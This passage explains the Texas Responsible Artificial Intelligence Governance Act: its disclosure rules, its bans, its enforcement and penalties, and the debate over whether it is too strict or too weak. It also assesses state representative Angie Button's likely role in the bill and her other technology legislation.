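State and local agencies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, even if it would be obvious. They must give this notice in plain language before or during the interaction, and can do so by linking to a separate web page. Health care providers must also tell patients when they use AI in treatment. That rule refers back to the one for agencies, so it isn't entirely clear whether it covers private doctors.

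The law bans government bodies from "social scoring", which means rating people by their behavior or personal traits in ways that lead to unfair treatment or violate their rights. It also bars them from using AI to identify people without their consent from biometric data, such as fingerprints and voiceprints, or from images gathered online, if the gathering would violate those people's existing rights. Public universities and hospital districts are exempt from both rules.

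Other bans apply to companies and individuals as well as to government. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* prohibits anyone from developing or deploying an AI system that intentionally encourages people to hurt themselves, hurt others or commit crimes. It also prohibits developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes, and bans chatbots that imitate a child in sexual conversations.

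The rule on discrimination only bans developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to discriminate illegally, and unequal results alone don't prove that intent. If a hiring program rejected far more women than men, for example, the state would need other evidence that its developer or the employer meant to discriminate. Insurers that follow the state's rules on unfair discrimination are exempt, and federally insured banks count as compliant if they follow banking law.

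Only the attorney general can sue under the law. The process usually starts when someone files a complaint on the attorney general's website. The attorney general can then demand information from the company, such as the system's purpose, the type of data used to train it, and its known limitations. If the attorney general finds a violation, the company can avoid a lawsuit by fixing it and explaining in writing what it did within 60 days.

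A court can impose a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that a company could have fixed but didn't, and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it couldn't fix. Continuing violations carry penalties of $2,000 to $40,000 a day. The law also gives companies several defenses. For example, a developer isn't liable just because someone else used its system for a banned purpose, and a company can avoid liability if it finds a violation through its own testing.

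The sandbox lets approved companies test AI systems for up to three years, or longer with the state's permission, without some of the licenses they would normally need. They must report every quarter on the system's performance and how they are reducing its risks. The state can't exempt them from TRAIGA's own bans.

A new Texas Artificial Intelligence Council advises the Legislature and trains state and local agencies, but it cannot issue binding rules. The governor appoints three of its seven members, and the lieutenant governor and the Speaker appoint two each.

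How much the law changes state government depends partly on later budgets, because an agency does not have to carry out a new duty in a given year unless the Legislature has provided money for it. The Legislative Budget Board expected the law to cost about $25 million through August 2027 and to require 20 new employees, according to Texas Policy Research's *HB 149 Legislative Priority*.

### Was it too strict or too weak?

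Kevin Welch, president of the digital rights group EFF-Austin, liked that the bill focused on "real harms and not hypothetical sci-fi scenarios". But he objected that it did not let people sue companies that had violated their rights, and warned that laws like this often turn out to be "a lot of nice words and sentiments". David Dunmoyer of the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a research institute that supported the bill, saw the limit on lawsuits as a strength because it gave companies clear rules and protected them from endless litigation.

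Texas Policy Research opposed the bill, arguing that compliance costs would fall hardest on small companies and on open-source developers, who publish their software for others to use and modify. It wanted lighter rules for small firms and an exemption for noncommercial open-source projects.

Its concern about penalties looks overstated, since companies get 60 days to fix a problem and the state can't seek a penalty over a system that nobody has deployed. Its concern about investigations is stronger, because the attorney general can demand information after a single complaint, and answering would take a larger share of a small firm's time and money than of a large firm's.

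Welch's criticism seems more serious. Many of the bans require proof of intent, which is hard to get, and only one office can bring a case. Some of the banned conduct, such as illegal discrimination, was already against the law, so TRAIGA mainly added another way to punish it. After the final House vote, Capriglione called the result "the nation's most robust, outcomes-based AI regulatory framework," according to Pluribus News' *Texas lawmakers approve sweeping AI bill*. That description is hard to accept for a law with so many exemptions and defenses.

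### Button's part in TRAIGA

Button was a joint author of the bill, so she formally shared responsibility for it with Capriglione and ranked above the co-authors, who signed on in support. The other joint authors were Republicans Greg Bonnen and Angelia Orr and Democrat Salman Bhojani.

Button probably joined work on the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* late. The bill Capriglione filed and the rewrite Bhojani offered in committee both list Capriglione as the only author. The version the House passed lists Button right after him, along with other colleagues, but most of the bill's main features were in place by then. She may have helped negotiate the text or win votes for it, but there is no clear sign that a particular provision came from her.

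Button almost certainly voted for the bill on April 23. The published totals don't give names, but they account for all 150 members, with 146 voting yes, three voting no, and one present but not voting, as the Speaker usually is. Button was a joint author of the bill, so she is very unlikely to have voted no. She probably also voted to accept the Senate's changes on May 30, though that is less certain because ten members were absent and opposition had grown.

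The bill Button put her name to differed significantly from the one that became law, because the Senate changed it before that second vote. The House version had defined AI as technology that uses data to train statistical models. The Senate widened the definition to cover any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions. It also added the exemption for public universities and hospital districts and the special treatment of banks.

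The Legislature also passed Senate Bill 1964 in 2025, on how state agencies use AI. It grew out of work by Capriglione and Tan Parker, a Republican state senator, and Capriglione carried it in the House. It is not clear how Button voted on that bill or on the 2023 law that created the first advisory council. The Texas House journal records a vote of 126 to 12 on correcting the text of Senate Bill 1964, but that is weak evidence of who supported the bill itself.

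Button doesn't seem to have given a widely reported opinion on AI risk, AI safety or the government's use of AI. News coverage of TRAIGA quoted Capriglione, outside experts and advocacy groups. Button may have discussed these subjects at a hearing or a local event that drew little attention.

According to the Texas Legislature's official analysis of the bill, AI is a tremendous opportunity, but AI systems without proper checks could compromise people's privacy, perpetuate bias or make harmful mistakes. Button may well agree with all of this, but the analysis explains the whole bill and isn't her own statement.

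### Her other technology work

Button served on the House Technology Committee in 2013, according to LegiPlex's *House Technology Committee*. That was more than a decade before TRAIGA, while she was still working for Texas Instruments.

She does not seem to have had a prominent role in the Legislature's main technology caucus, if she belonged to it at all, and none of the four accounts cited here mentions her. The Innovation and Technology Caucus began in 2015, according to the podcast Austin Next, and brings together members of both parties to learn about the industry and encourage its growth. Capriglione chaired it, according to Government Technology's *State Legislator Honored for Dedication to Technological Innovation*, and TechNet's *Why form a tech caucus?* names the Republican Dwayne Bohac as chair at another time. Members have also visited the Army's modernization headquarters in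 Austin, where they discussed the state of technology in Texas, according to the U.S. Army's *Futures Command discusses tech innovation with Texas House members*.

In 2023 Button had some role in a bill on "decentralized" associations and the use of blockchain, a digital record shared across many computers, for certain business purposes. LegiPlex lists the bill among hers for that session but doesn't make clear whether she wrote it or only signed on. The bill cleared a House committee in May but did not become law.

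She was the lead author of two technology bills in the 2025 session, and both failed. House Bill 1268 would have created a Texas technology and innovation program. She filed it in November 2024, and a House committee approved it on April 1, 2025. House Bill 112, which would have allowed science park districts in certain counties, got further. The House passed it on May 13, but it never reached the governor.

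She had more success that year as a co-author. LegiPlex's *Angie Button 2025* lists her as a co-author of House Bills 1481 and 127. House Bill 1481 is a law on school policies for students' use of phones and other personal devices. House Bill 127 aims to protect universities from "foreign adversaries," deals with the crime of stealing trade secrets, and increases a criminal penalty.

The House passed House Bill 127 on May 15, the Senate passed it two weeks later, and Abbott signed it on June 20, two days before he signed TRAIGA. House Bill 127 could affect AI research, since universities do a lot of it, but the bill's official description doesn't mention AI. The law has more in common with the 2023 debate over foreign land purchases than with TRAIGA, because it addresses threats from foreign adversaries, while TRAIGA addresses harmful uses of AI by anyone. Button was a co-author, which shows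 that she backed the bill but not that she helped write it.
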